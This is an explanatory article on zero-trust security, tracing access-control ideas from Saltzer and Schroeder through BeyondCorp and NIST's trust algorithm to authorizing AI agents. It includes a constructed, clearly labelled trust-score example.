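# Zero-trust architecture and the trust algorithm: access decisions for each request, from office networks to AI agents

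## How computer systems decide who may do what

Zero trust is an approach to computer security in which no person, device or program gains access to anything just because of its location on a network. Someone who requests a file from a desk at headquarters must pass the same checks as someone who requests it from a café, and passing them for one file does not give access to another. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the aim as accurate decisions on individual requests. Each decision should grant only as much access as the task needs, and defenders should assume that an attacker has already entered the network. The guide calls the procedure for making each decision the trust algorithm.

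Rose and colleagues wrote for organisations with staff, laptops and cloud services. Companies now also give access to AI agents, programs that act for a person with little supervision, so they must decide what each agent may do. Much of the vocabulary for these decisions dates from the 1970s.

### Who is asking, and what they may do

A system authenticates a requester by verifying its identity, and authorizes it by granting access to something specific. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, distinguishes the two and uses an airline to show why authorization needs its own rules. A reservation agent may make bookings, and may cancel them for passengers whose names the agent can supply. A boarding agent may also print the full passenger list for the flights he is responsible for. A password check would confirm that both employees are who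 they claim to be, but the airline has a reason to keep the list from the reservation agent. If the police ask for it, the airline wants the request to reach the right level of management first.

Authentication rarely establishes identity with certainty. A password's strength depends on its secrecy and length. Saltzer and Schroeder count 456,976 possible four-letter passwords, enough to discourage a person typing guesses, but a computer that tries a million a second can test them all in under half a second. Multi-factor authentication makes impersonation harder by requiring a second kind of proof, such as a one-time code from a phone. Rose and colleagues therefore treat identity as a level of confidence, and they make authorization depend on whether that level is high enough for the requested resource. For example, a weakly identified visitor might reasonably be allowed to see the canteen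 menu but not the payroll.

A subject is whoever or whatever asks for access. Rose and colleagues use the term for the combination of a user, an application or service, and a device, so the same employee can get different access decisions on a company laptop and a borrowed tablet. A resource is anything the system protects, including data, printers, computing capacity and the actuators that move physical machinery.

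Once a system grants access, the grant usually stays in force for a period called a session, for instance from login to logout. During a session the subject often carries an access token, a digital credential that lets its holder use a resource until the token expires or somebody revokes it. The subject's software sends the token with each request, so the system doesn't have to ask for a password every time. Saltzer and Schroeder describe an earlier form of the access token, the "capability", as an unforgeable ticket that the system accepts as proof of authority. They also discuss the alternative of attaching a list of authorized names to the resource. Removing a name from the list shuts that person out at the next lookup, but a ticket already issued keeps working unless the system has some way to cancel it.

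The principle of least privilege is the usual guide to how much access to grant. As Saltzer and Schroeder state it, every program and every user should operate with the smallest set of privileges needed for the job. Their main reason is that this limits the damage an accident or error can cause. It also leaves investigators fewer programs to examine if someone misuses a privilege. In practice, the principle applies to actions as well as objects, so an employee who only needs to read a customer file should not also be allowed to change or delete it.

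### The perimeter and the space behind it

For a long time, organisations applied most of their checks at the perimeter, the boundary between their own network and everything outside. A firewall there filters incoming and outgoing traffic. A virtual private network (VPN) gives a remote worker an encrypted connection through the perimeter, after which the worker's laptop behaves much as if it were in the office. This model trusts traffic inside the perimeter by default, where trusting a request means accepting it without checking it again.

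Organisations had sensible reasons to build networks this way. Rose and colleagues explain that early security rules were largely static, and an organisation got the most from its effort by enforcing them at a few large choke points. A strong boundary also blocks many attacks from the internet. But subjects who had authenticated at the edge traditionally received access to a broad collection of resources, and an intruder with a subject's credentials gets the same access. The intruder then attempts lateral movement, going from the first machine to others on the same network to look for something worth stealing or breaking.

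Change Healthcare, a company that passes insurance claims and payments between American pharmacies, doctors and insurers, suffered such an attack in February 2024. Andrew Witty, chief executive of its parent, UnitedHealth Group, described it to Congress in *Testimony of Andrew Witty* (2024). On 12 February criminals used compromised login credentials to enter a portal that gave staff remote access to their desktops and did not require multi-factor authentication. They moved laterally through Change's systems and copied data out. Nine days after the first login they released ransomware, software that encrypts a victim's files so that the attackers can demand money for unlocking them. UnitedHealth cut the connections to Change's data centres, and Witty decided to pay the ransom. He testified that the files might hold personal information on a substantial proportion of people in America.

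The missing second factor understandably attracted most of the attention. Roll Call's *Change Healthcare lacked safeguards even as it gave security advice* (2024) reports that UnitedHealth required multi-factor authentication throughout the company, but this portal did not have it. A second factor might well have kept the intruders out, but it would not have limited what they could do once inside. Witty did not explain what checks they met there, beyond saying that they moved in "more sophisticated ways", so it is unclear from this case how freely Change's internal systems trusted one another. Still, one compromised login led within nine days to the encryption of systems far beyond the portal.

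An intruder does not always need a login, because the VPN device is itself a computer with flaws, and it sits at the most valuable point on the network boundary. In June 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies in the United States, New Zealand and Canada issued guidance on the problem, *Modern Approaches to Network Access Security*. SecurityWeek quoted its warning that an attacker who exploits such a device may get easy access across a large enterprise network. SecurityWeek also counted about two dozen VPN-related entries in CISA's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used.

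Rose and colleagues explain the weakness with an airport. Every passenger goes through a security checkpoint and then mixes with other passengers, airport employees and aircrew in the terminal, where everyone is considered trusted. The terminal is an implicit trust zone, an area where everything is trusted at least to the level of the last checkpoint. The checkpoint cannot protect the terminal from a threat it missed or from a person who decides to do harm after passing through.

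Real airports check passengers again at the gate, where staff look at each boarding pass before anyone gets onto the plane. In network terms, the gate is a second checkpoint placed close to one resource, with a far smaller zone of trust behind it. Rose and colleagues want networks to move roughly in this direction. They argue that a checkpoint can apply rules only at its own place in the flow of traffic, so specific rules require small zones.

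### One component decides, another enforces

Saltzer and Schroeder imagine protection as a wall around each object, with a guarded door. The guard needs to know who is allowed in, and each visitor needs a reliable way to prove their identity. Later designs divide the guard's job between two components. The policy decision point uses the rules to decide whether to allow a request, and the policy enforcement point, which sits in the request's path, lets it through or blocks it.

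Rose and colleagues took the two terms from XACML, a standard language for writing access rules that different programs can evaluate. *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0 Plus Errata 01* (2017), published by OASIS, the industry body that maintains the language, traces the terms to earlier joint work by two groups concerned with network management and matches them to a similar pair in an international standard. The division of labour is therefore much older than zero trust, and it does not by itself require frequent checks.

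Suppose a nurse tries to open a patient's record. The records application, acting as the enforcement point, holds the request and sends a query to the decision point. The query describes the nurse, the record, the action (such as reading or editing) and circumstances such as the time of day. If the rules depend on something missing from the query, such as the nurse's ward, another component can look it up. The decision point then evaluates the rules that apply and returns its decision, sometimes with an instruction, such as to log the access. The application carries out the decision and any instruction.

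XACML allows four answers to an access request: "Permit", "Deny", "Indeterminate" when the evaluation fails to reach a result, and "NotApplicable" when no rule covers the request. Someone must decide in advance whether the system grants access in the last two cases. Saltzer and Schroeder advise denying access by default and using rules to define when to permit it. They reason that a legitimate user who is wrongly refused will soon complain, while a wrongly admitted user may never be noticed.

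Separating the decision point from the enforcement point lets an organisation keep its rules in one place and apply them everywhere access is controlled. Even with perfect rules, this arrangement can fail in two ways. The decision point may receive wrong or outdated information, and some requests may bypass the enforcement point.

### AI agents and delegated authority

An AI agent here means a language model that chooses and calls tools in a loop. A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. A tool is ordinary software that fetches information or performs an action, such as searching a mailbox, reading a file, sending a message or running a program. The agent's surrounding software gives the model an instruction and a list of available tools. The model replies with the tool it has chosen and the details of the call. The software executes the call and returns the result to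 the model, and the cycle repeats until the model produces a final response.

*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft concept paper from NIST, uses a broader definition that includes other software. It covers systems that can decide and act autonomously, with limited human supervision, towards complex goals. The paper's diagram of such a system includes the same loop, in which the agent fetches tools and data for the model several times before it responds. The paper excludes systems that consist of a language model alone and those that only look up documents to improve an answer.

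An agent asked to arrange a meeting with a colleague might read the user's calendar, find two free afternoons, check the colleague's calendar, notice in an old email that the colleague prefers mornings, start over with a different week, and send an invitation. No programmer wrote that sequence in advance. With a conventional calendar program, an administrator could in principle read the code and list the permissions the program would need. Booth and colleagues pose as an open question how to establish least privilege for an agent whose required actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". An agent with too few permissions stops halfway through the job, and the easy remedy is to grant it every permission the user has.

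The agent accesses a calendar on the user's authority, not its own. To delegate authority is to let another party use some of one's permissions on one's behalf. The user can do this without sharing a password. Under OAuth, a widely used authorization standard, a server can issue the agent an access token that covers certain resources, and the agent presents the token when it calls a tool. The Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting agents to outside tools and data, relies on OAuth for this. An agent may in turn delegate part of its task, and the authority that goes with it, to another agent.

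Delegation puts two identities behind one request, the user's and the agent's. The calendar server receives a valid token whether the user pressed a button or the agent decided, nine steps into a task, to check the calendar, and the difference may matter a good deal. Booth and colleagues want systems to tell agents apart from people, tie each agent to a particular user, and record what the agent did under its own identity. They also raise the problem that an agent may be allowed to read each of several sources, but the answer it assembles from them may be more sensitive than any one source, and perhaps more than its user is authorized to see. Their paper is a request for comments and does not settle these issues. It drew over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the announcement of a conference talk scheduled for November by one of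 the paper's four authors.

### How often, on what evidence, and where

Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation requires a system to check every access to every object for authority. Designers can follow this rule strictly inside a single computer. In the simplest machine Saltzer and Schroeder describe, hardware in the path to memory compares each address that a program requests with two stored numbers, one for where the program's region starts and one for how far it extends. A request outside the region fails. The hardware can check every request because it needs only those two numbers, which are stored locally.

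On a company network, the evidence for an access decision is spread across several systems. One records whether an employee still works there, another whether the laptop has its latest security updates, and a third might have detected odd behaviour an hour ago. Collecting all this takes time, and users dislike waiting, so designers are tempted to check once and reuse the answer. Saltzer and Schroeder asked designers to be sceptical of this shortcut, and insisted that a system update its remembered answers whenever someone's authority changes. They acknowledged that this can cause problems. For example, an owner may realise that a file contains sensitive data while somebody else has it open. Letting the reader finish may be unacceptable, but cutting the reader off at once may ruin the work in progress.

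Moving the access check closer to the resource shrinks the trusted zone behind it, but requires more checkpoints, each of which needs current information and adds some delay. An AI agent may also make a long series of tool calls under a single login, none of which its user sees. Designers therefore have to decide how often a system should make access decisions, on what evidence, and where between the subject and the resource.

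## From trusted networks to checks on each request, 2004–2019

Representatives of large, mostly European companies founded the Jericho Forum in early 2004 because they thought the network perimeter was getting in the way of their business. Its members called their programme "de-perimeterisation". In TaoSecurity's *The Jericho Forum* (2005), a blogger recalls reading about the group in March 2004, two months after it formed.

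Bleech (2005) set out the case for the Forum in *Visioning White Paper*, with contributions from staff at Airbus, BP, Rolls-Royce and Royal Mail, among others. The arguments concerned cost and collaboration more than intruders. Companies wanted to work with suppliers and customers over the public internet, and it had become too expensive to extend private networks to all of them. Outsourcing had also spread the ownership of computer systems across several firms. Security products were still designed on the assumption that an organisation owned and controlled its infrastructure, and that everyone who needed access belonged to some organisation. An academic working from home on a short contract fitted neither assumption.

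Bleech describes de-perimeterisation as redesigning security perimeters, and the Jericho Forum did not ask companies to remove them. The eleven "commandments" it issued in 2007 allow boundary firewalls to keep providing basic protection, but add that individual systems and data must be able to protect themselves, and that protection is generally easier the closer it is to the asset. They also say that a device should keep to its own security policy even on an untrusted network. The Forum accepted location as one of several factors that could affect the level of trust, along with the user's role, the type of transaction and its risk.

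Another commandment requires systems to manage permissions for people outside their owner's control, and to trust another organisation to identify those people. This was probably the most ambitious part of the programme. Bleech had allowed three to five years to achieve the whole vision. When the Forum later published a framework for collaboration between companies, Information Age's *The Jericho Forum’s demolition framework* described its list of technologies and practices as welcome but well short of a simple recipe.

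In the same decade, the US Defense Department was planning a network called the "black core", after the military term for encrypted traffic. Users' equipment would encrypt data before sending it into the shared network, so anyone tapping the core would see only ciphertext. Rose and colleagues describe the black core as a move from defending a perimeter to securing individual transactions. Encryption protects data in transit, but someone still has to decide who may receive it.

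### Zero trust at Forrester

John Kindervag, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, brought the phrase "zero trust" into use. ISC2's *15 Years of Zero Trust* (2025) gives his report *No More Chewy Centers* (2010) as the generally accepted origin of the term. The report's title comes from an old saying among security staff that a network should be like an M&M, hard outside and soft inside. An endnote in the report says that zero trust builds on ideas from the Jericho Forum.

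Kindervag worried mostly about insiders. His main example is Philip Cummings, who worked on the help desk of a company that supplied software to the three big American credit bureaus. Cummings had access to the passwords and subscription codes of the bureaus' clients, and a criminal group offered him $60 for each credit report. He left the job in 2000, but until 2002 his partners used a laptop he had programmed to download reports automatically. The scheme exposed about 30,000 people to identity theft and cost at least $2.7 million. Neither his employer nor the bureaus noticed. Ford's credit company discovered the fraud after it reviewed its bills and received complaints from consumers.

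Kindervag concludes that a network should treat all traffic as untrusted, whatever its origin. Firewalls of the time had one port labelled "trusted" and another labelled "untrusted", and he argues that nobody can tell which cable belongs in which port. A packet, a small unit of network data, contains only claims about its sender, and an intruder can forge an address or obtain a password. He therefore recommends securing access to every resource regardless of location, enforcing least privilege, and inspecting and logging all traffic, both inside the network and at its edge.

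The Cummings case supports the last two recommendations better than the first. His partners misused real credentials, so encrypting the connection would have made no difference. The more obvious failure was that access connected with his job continued after the job ended. Someone watching the traffic might have noticed the steady downloads, and cancelling the codes would have stopped them.

In his second report, *Build Security Into Your Network's DNA* (2010), Kindervag proposes a layout for such a network. A powerful device called a segmentation gateway sits at the centre and combines firewalls, intrusion detection and access control. Around it are small zones, each holding resources with similar functions and rules. Traffic between zones passes through the gateway, which also sends a copy to a separate zone for analysis. Kindervag rejects the cheaper option of dividing a network with virtual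 LANs, software settings that assign machines to separate groups. He compares them to the yellow line on a road, which marks where drivers should stay but can't stop them from crossing it.

He called the architecture theoretical and acknowledged that nobody could buy it yet, though he named several vendors whose products he thought were close. The gateway also connects zones rather than individual machines, so it might not stop lateral movement within a zone. In 2014, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, published a specification for a related design, the software-defined perimeter. In this design, a controller authenticates the user and the device before a gateway accepts a connection to the particular service they may use. Until then, an outsider scanning the network cannot see the service.

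### Decisions that continue during use

In Kindervag's first report, the system grants access based on the identity a user asserts, then monitors what the user does. The report does not specify how the system should use what it observes to make a new access decision. Jaehong Park and Ravi Sandhu, then both at George Mason University, had worked out a formal way to do this six years earlier.

Park and Sandhu (2004), in *The UCONABC Usage Control Model*, observe that access control systems usually check a request only once and then let the access continue. This works well enough for briefly opening a file, but poorly for a connection that stays open all day. Their alternative, usage control (UCON), covers the whole period of use. Many of their examples come from the sale of e-books and music, where the seller wants some control over the product after delivery.

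ABC stands for the model's three kinds of test. Authorizations compare attributes of the subject and the resource, such as the credit in a customer's account and the price of a song. Obligations are actions that someone must perform, such as accepting a licence or keeping an advertisement open. Conditions concern the surroundings, such as the time of day or whether the system is under attack. Park and Sandhu concede that the boundaries are somewhat fuzzy. For example, a designer could treat an internet address as an attribute of the subject or as a condition about location.

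A system can run each test before use, during use or both. For an authorization test before use, the rule is:

allowed(s, o, r) ⇒ preA(ATT(s), ATT(o), r)

Here s is the subject, o the resource (Park and Sandhu call it the object) and r the right requested, such as reading. ATT stands for attributes and preA for the test. The arrow means that the system can allow access only if the test succeeds. Success alone does not guarantee access, because other rules may also apply. For a test during use, the rule is:

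stopped(s, o, r) ⇐ ¬onA(ATT(s), ATT(o), r)

The symbol ¬ means "not", so if the ongoing test onA fails, the system revokes the right and stops the use. This arrow points the other way, so one failed test is enough to end the access. Obligations and conditions have matching rules. For example, a worker whose permission covers only the night shift loses access when the shift ends, even halfway through a document.

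Access itself can also change attributes. When a customer with prepaid credit opens an e-book, the system deducts the price, and the lower balance affects the next decision. Park and Sandhu call such attributes mutable, in contrast to those that only an administrator can change. The system can update a mutable attribute before, during or after use.

Park and Sandhu combine the kind of test, its timing and the timing of any update, then discard the combinations they consider unlikely to be useful, which leaves sixteen basic models. A system that tests only before use gains nothing by updating attributes during use, because the new values can affect only later requests. Conditions, such as the time of day, never update attributes because they are outside any one subject's control. Seven of the models cover authorizations, seven cover obligations and two cover conditions. Real systems would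 usually mix several of them.

One of Park and Sandhu's examples shows how revocation in mid-use works. Suppose at most ten people may use a database at once, and a newcomer displaces whoever has been connected longest. Let n be the number of current users and start(s) the time at which subject s connected. In slightly simplified notation, the rules are:

```
request:   allowed(s, o, r) ⇒ true
on entry:  n ← n + 1; record start(s)
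during:    stopped(s, o, r) ⇐ n > 10 and start(s) is the earliest on record
on exit:   delete start(s); n ← n − 1
```

Suppose ten people are connected, and Ana, who arrived at 9:00, has been there longest. When an eleventh person connects at 11:30, n rises to 11. The stopping rule now applies only to Ana, so the system disconnects her. This returns n to 10, and the rule no longer applies to anyone. Nothing about Ana, her laptop or her permissions changed at 11:30, so no check at 9:00, however strict, could have shown that she would have to leave.

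If the system disconnected whoever had been idle longest, it would also have to record each user's latest activity throughout the session. So the choice of rule determines what information the system must collect, and when.

The model requires an ongoing test to hold at every moment, but a real system checks at intervals or when some event occurs. Park and Sandhu let the builders choose when to check. They also assume a trusted source of current attribute values and leave delegation for later work. They write that ongoing authorization was rarely implemented at the time.

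Later researchers found it difficult even to write the rules precisely. *Specifying a Usage Control System* reports that continuous authorization adds significant complexity compared with XACML-style rules, and names concurrency, where several things happen at once, as one of the challenges. In the database example, if the system deletes Ana's start time a moment before it lowers the count, a check in between would find eleven users and disconnect the next person as well.

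Risk-adaptive access control, which the US National Security Agency promoted in the same years, dealt with another weakness of fixed rules. Under such rules, an officer who lacks the right clearance can't get a file, however urgently she needs it. A risk-adaptive system would weigh the estimated risk of releasing the file against the operational need, and sometimes grant a request that the ordinary rule would refuse. This would require defensible estimates of both the risk and the need, which are hard to obtain.

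### One request through Google's BeyondCorp

In January 2010 Google disclosed that intruders had broken into its corporate systems and stolen intellectual property, as part of a campaign known as Operation Aurora. According to *A New Approach to Enterprise Security*, a website about Google's BeyondCorp model, the attack led the company to rethink how employees and devices reached its internal applications. BeyondCorp was the result. In *BeyondCorp*, Ward and Beyer (2014) describe a plan to remove the need for a privileged intranet and move the company's applications to the internet.

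When a Google employee in a café opens an internal finance application on her work laptop, much of the access decision is ready before she clicks. *BeyondCorp* (Osborn, McWilliams and colleagues, 2016) describes a device inventory that collects data about every known machine from more than 15 sources and typically takes in about three million changes a day. Software reports some of the data, such as the laptop's operating system version and the result of its latest security scan. IT staff enter other details by hand, including the laptop's assigned owner.

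The inventory first has to match the records that describe the same laptop. One source may list it by the serial number of its hard drive and another by the address of its network card, and repair staff may replace either part. Google therefore installs a digital certificate on each device as a lasting identifier. If the same certificate turns up on a second machine, the system detects that the other identifiers do not match and lowers its level of trust.

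A program called the Trust Inferer then uses the combined record to assign the laptop a trust tier. The higher the tier, the more sensitive the resources the laptop may reach. The top tier might require an encrypted disk, recent security patches and agreement among all the data sources. A laptop without some minor patches might drop to a middle tier and lose access to certain applications. An infected laptop might reach only repair services, and a stolen one might reach nothing. At higher tiers, Google also asks users more often to prove they are present, and the device's credentials expire sooner.

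When the employee clicks, her request goes to an access proxy, a server that stands in front of the internal web applications and acts as the policy enforcement point. The proxy identifies her and her laptop and consults the access control engine, which serves as the decision point. The engine answers yes or no. It requires at least that

tier(laptop) ≥ minimum tier(finance application)

and it checks any other rules for that application, such as who may use it and whether the user must provide a second factor. If the answer is yes, the proxy forwards the request. Cittadini, Beyer and Saltonstall (2016) add that the proxy first removes her login credentials, so the application behind it cannot reuse them.

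Being in a café makes no difference to the decision, although Google may restrict requests from internet addresses that it knows to be malicious.

Google computes tiers in advance partly so that the proxy has less to calculate for each request. This also lets the company act on devices before they make a request. When researchers found Stagefright, a serious flaw in Android, Google blocked devices that might be vulnerable without waiting for them to request access. But a decision made for each request may still rest on outdated information. Osborn and colleagues report that a change usually reaches the gateways in under a second, while changes from sources that the inventory must poll can take several minutes. The Trust Inferer also re-evaluates devices that stop sending updates, so they cannot keep an old tier indefinitely.

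### Migration, exceptions and mistakes

Google replaced its old network in stages. Osborn and colleagues began with rules that copied the existing perimeter, applied them only to untrusted devices, and left enforcement on the privileged network unchanged. Meanwhile, they simulated the new rules on records of real traffic to see what would break. They also used the firewalls on employees' own machines to log connections that would fail on an unprivileged network. Some of those connections led to services that the company had supposedly shut down but that were still running with no clear purpose.

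Older programs caused more work than web applications. Employees could reach internal web services only through the access proxy, so every such service had to move behind it. *BeyondCorp: The Access Proxy* reports that handling web traffic alone was not enough. Other protocols, such as the one engineers use to log in to remote machines, needed additional solutions and changes to the software on users' devices.

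When a service could not yet comply, Google granted an exception with a named owner and an expiry date, and software enforced both. This put pressure on the people responsible for the service instead of its users. Google also used exceptions to block vulnerable devices before its scanners could detect a new flaw, and to admit equipment that could not hold a certificate. As exceptions accumulated, it became harder to explain why someone had been denied access. Google eventually built a tool that traced the reasons for a device's tier and suggested repairs. An employee with a locked laptop could sometimes run the diagnosis from a phone that was still trusted.

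Many wrong refusals began with clerical errors. Staff mistyped serial numbers when shipments arrived, and technicians moved parts between machines during repairs. A single record might then describe two laptops, and someone might have to examine the hardware to separate them. Osborn and colleagues warn that mismatched data on a tiny fraction of devices could lock hundreds or even thousands of employees out of their applications. They test the system with artificial records whose correct tier they already know. Because a serious failure might also lock out the repair staff, a very small group can restore an earlier state of the inventory from its log.

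In *Migrating to BeyondCorp*, Peck, Beyer and colleagues say that Google completed the move without reducing productivity. Osborn and colleagues believe that the move substantially improved security, and report that a larger share of Google's devices now had the latest patches. These claims come from the people who built the system, at a company that later sold a product under the same name. Google did not run the old and new networks side by side and count intrusions on each, so its papers cannot show how many attacks BeyondCorp prevented. The reported difficulties are more persuasive, since Google had little reason to exaggerate them. They suggest that a company with a less complete inventory, or fewer engineers to correct it, would have more trouble.

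Google also had the advantage of running the inventory, the proxy and the applications itself, so it could lower a laptop's tier and expect its own gateways to respond, usually within a second. The Jericho Forum had been concerned with companies that share systems with outsiders, where one firm identifies the user and another runs the application. The NIST guide of 2020 generalised much of what Google had built, but a company that wanted to withdraw a user's access to another firm's application still needed a way to tell that firm. Standards for sending such signals came later.

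## The NIST architecture of 2020 and its trust algorithm

NIST published its zero-trust guide, SP 800-207, in August 2020 for the people who design civilian government systems in the United States. While preparing it, Rose and colleagues invited vendors to present their products. They concluded that no single product supplied everything a zero-trust network needs, and that the market was not mature enough for widespread adoption. The guide therefore describes components by function and leaves each organisation to choose its products. *Complying with Cybersecurity Legislation* (2026), a case study of the European Union's NIS2 cybersecurity rules, still repeats the guide's account of the trust algorithm almost unchanged.

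### Seven tenets

Many definitions of zero trust concentrated on what to remove, usually the firewall at the edge of the network. Rose and colleagues instead list what a zero-trust architecture should include. In shortened form, their seven tenets are:

1. Every data source and computing service counts as a resource. An organisation may include employees' own devices if they can reach its systems.
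2. The organisation secures all communication, inside its own network as well as outside.
3. The organisation grants access to individual resources for one session at a time, with the least privilege the task needs.
4. A dynamic policy determines access. It considers the current state of the user's identity, the application and the device, and may also consider behaviour and surroundings, such as a reported attack.
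5. The organisation monitors the security of all its devices and trusts none of them inherently.
6. Authentication and authorization come before access. Monitoring continues afterwards, and the system may ask users to prove their identity again.
7. The organisation collects as much information as possible about its devices, network and traffic, and uses it to improve security.

Rose and colleagues present the tenets as an ideal that an organisation may not fully reach. The tenets do not cover anonymous visitors to public websites, since an organisation cannot impose its internal rules on them.

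*Trust Quantification on Zero Trust Architecture* (Nam, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on trust scores, points out that collecting everything possible, as the seventh tenet requires, could conflict with privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. These laws allow an organisation to collect only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose.

### One request through the architecture

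Rose and colleagues divide the policy decision point into two components. The policy engine decides whether to grant, deny or revoke access, and logs its decision. The policy administrator carries out the decision by opening or closing the connection. Some products combine the two components in a single service.

In the guide's typical scenario, an employee with a company laptop wants to open the human resources database. A program on the laptop forwards the request to the policy administrator, which passes it to the policy engine. The engine runs the trust algorithm. If the engine approves the request, the administrator sends connection details, such as a network address and a session key, to the program on the laptop and to a gateway directly in front of the database. The laptop and the gateway then connect and exchange encrypted data.

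The program and the gateway together form the policy enforcement point. This layout is one of four in the guide, which differ mainly in where they put enforcement. The connection closes when the employee finishes, or earlier if the policy administrator orders it, for instance because the session timed out or the employee failed to reauthenticate.

Requests, decisions and connection details travel on one channel, which Rose and colleagues call the control plane. The application's own traffic, here the HR records, travels on a separate channel called the data plane. Ordinary laptops and databases cannot directly reach the control plane, and only the enforcement point communicates on both. An intruder who takes over a laptop can therefore ask for access, but should not be able to send the gateway a forged order to open. The database may also stay hidden until the administrator sets up a path,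 as in a software-defined perimeter.

### The five inputs

The trust algorithm uses five kinds of information. One is the access request, which identifies the resource and the action. The request can also include details about the requester's software, such as the operating system version and whether the application is on an approved list.

The subject database lists people and programs, along with their privileges. Rose and colleagues want organisations to assign privileges individually, not just by role. Someone who joins the HR department, for example, would not automatically get access to every HR file.

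The asset database holds the known state of each device, which the engine compares with what it can observe. If the database lists a laptop as fully updated but the laptop reports outdated software, the engine may restrict or deny access.

The resource requirements set the minimum conditions for access to a particular resource. For the HR database, they might include a second authentication factor and a ban on connections from overseas addresses. Rose and colleagues recommend that those responsible for the data write these conditions with those responsible for the work that uses it.

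Threat intelligence covers newly discovered attacks and malware, and sometimes suspicious traffic from the requesting device. It is the only input that an outside service will probably control.

An organisation may set the weight of each input itself, or it may buy a product with proprietary weights. If it buys such a product, its staff may be unable to explain why the system refused a request.

### Criteria, scores and history

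A criteria-based trust algorithm grants access only if the request meets every condition for the resource. A score-based algorithm combines weighted values from the inputs into a confidence level and compares it with a threshold. If the level is too low, the system can deny the request or grant only part of the requested access, such as permission to read a file but not change it.

Criteria can also produce more than a yes or no. The analyst firm KuppingerCole's commentary *A Look at NIST's Zero Trust Architecture* argues that the guide should have cited version 3.0 of XACML, the access rule language, instead of version 2.0. The newer version can attach an obligation to a decision, such as requiring stronger authentication for a risky request. Its methods for combining rules also better fit the guide's description of trust algorithms.

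Trust algorithms also differ in whether they consider the subject's history. A singular algorithm evaluates each request alone, which can be faster but may miss an attack that stays within the subject's permitted role. A contextual algorithm also considers the subject's recent behaviour, so the policy engine must keep a record of it and the enforcement points must report what subjects do.

Rose and colleagues illustrate the difference with an HR employee who normally opens 20 to 30 employee records in a working day. If the number suddenly exceeds 100, a contextual algorithm may send an alert, because an attacker could be using the account to copy records. A singular algorithm may miss the change, since each request looks ordinary for someone in HR. In another example, an accountant who usually works office hours tries to open the financial system in the middle of the night from an unfamiliar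 location. The system could require stronger proof of identity before granting access.

An engine can use or ignore history whether it relies on criteria or scores. A fixed limit of 100 records a day is a criterion, but the engine needs the day's history to apply it. An engine could also score each request without looking at earlier requests.

Rose and colleagues write that a trust algorithm should ideally be contextual, though an organisation's infrastructure may not allow it. Their main reason is that an attacker with a stolen password and laptop can pass the usual identity and device checks, so behaviour may be the only visible difference from the real user. They consider combining history with scores the most promising approach. A score can change as soon as the evidence does, without an administrator having to rewrite a fixed rule.

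### A worked example

The guide contains no formula for a trust score. The example below is constructed, and all its numbers are invented. Let I, D, B and C be scores between 0 and 1 for identity, device, behaviour and circumstances such as time and location. The total score is

S = 0.40·I + 0.25·D + 0.25·B + 0.10·C

The HR database requires a score of at least 0.70 to read a record and 0.85 to change one. The table compares an ordinary day with a day when the same account opens more than 100 records.

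| | Weight | Ordinary day | More than 100 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Device | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Behaviour | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Circumstances | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| **Total score S** | | **0.93** | **0.755** |

The employee can read and change records on the ordinary day, but the account can only read them on the unusual day. This restriction is little help against a thief, who only needs to read the records. The strong identity and device scores have offset the abnormal behaviour, but a thief with the employee's password and laptop would have the same scores.

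Even a behaviour score of zero would leave the total at 0.705, just above the threshold for reading. So with these weights, strange behaviour cannot stop this account from reading records while its other scores stay high.

Raising the reading threshold to 0.80 would block the account, but it would also block a colleague whose behaviour is normal and whose only problem is a device score of 0.30, for a total of 0.78. A more precise remedy is to keep the threshold and add a separate minimum for behaviour:

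allow reading only if S ≥ 0.70 and B ≥ 0.50

The account with a behaviour score of 0.20 now fails, whatever its other scores are. An account with B at the minimum of 0.50 has a total of 0.83 and can read but not write.

Taking the minimum also means that a low behaviour score is enough to refuse a request, so errors in that score matter more. An HR employee who opens 100 records for the annual pay review, for example, might get a low score. An organisation could respond to a low score by asking for a manager's approval before it blocks the account.

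### How researchers compute and test scores

Bradatsch, Miroshkin and colleagues (2024), in *Zero Trust Score-based Network-level Access Control in Enterprise Networks*, call this offsetting effect "trust compensation". They argue that a high device score should not make up for an untrustworthy user. Their method calculates separate scores for the user, the device and the communication channel, and each must exceed the threshold.

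They also searched the literature for attributes that could contribute to a score, and found 29 that suit a company network. Ten describe the user, including typing habits and usual working hours, sixteen describe the device, and three describe the channel. Much of the earlier work had assigned fixed weights to such attributes without explaining the weights, and many papers gave no method for choosing the threshold.

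Bradatsch and colleagues calculate the threshold from nine risk attributes, including the sensitivity of the data and whether the network is under attack. For the scores, they use subjective logic, a form of probability that treats missing evidence separately from evidence against something. Belief, disbelief and uncertainty must add up to 1. The score is then

score = belief + uncertainty × base rate

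where the base rate is the probability assumed before any evidence, 0.5 by default. In one of their examples, a user called Alice enters her correct password after five failed attempts. The system assigns 0.2 to belief, 0.6 to disbelief because someone may have been guessing, and 0.2 to uncertainty because Alice may just have mistyped. Her score is 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.3. The server she wants to use has the latest updates, so its calculated risk is only 0.1, and Alice passes the check on the user.

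The numbers are only illustrative, but if 0.3 is the probability that the user is trustworthy, as Bradatsch and colleagues define it, the system has admitted someone who is probably untrustworthy. The rule grants access when the probability that a person is trustworthy exceeds the probability that access will cause damage, and it is not obvious why that should be enough.

The separate user and device scores solve only part of the HR problem. They prevent a good laptop from offsetting a suspicious user, but the user score combines authentication with behaviour, including the rate of requests, so a strong login could still offset requests for an abnormal number of records.

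*Agentic-ZTA* (2026) deals with this more directly by letting some checks veto a request. The system consists of several software agents that evaluate the request, and a refusal by any of the core agents is final. If none of them responds, the system also denies access. Otherwise, it calculates the average

T = Σ cᵢsᵢ / Σ cᵢ

where sᵢ is an agent's trust score and cᵢ its confidence in that score. The average must reach the threshold for the part of the network that contains the resource. If the HR system used this method and made behaviour a core check, 100 records could block the account outright. If behaviour were only a supporting check, a good login could offset it again.

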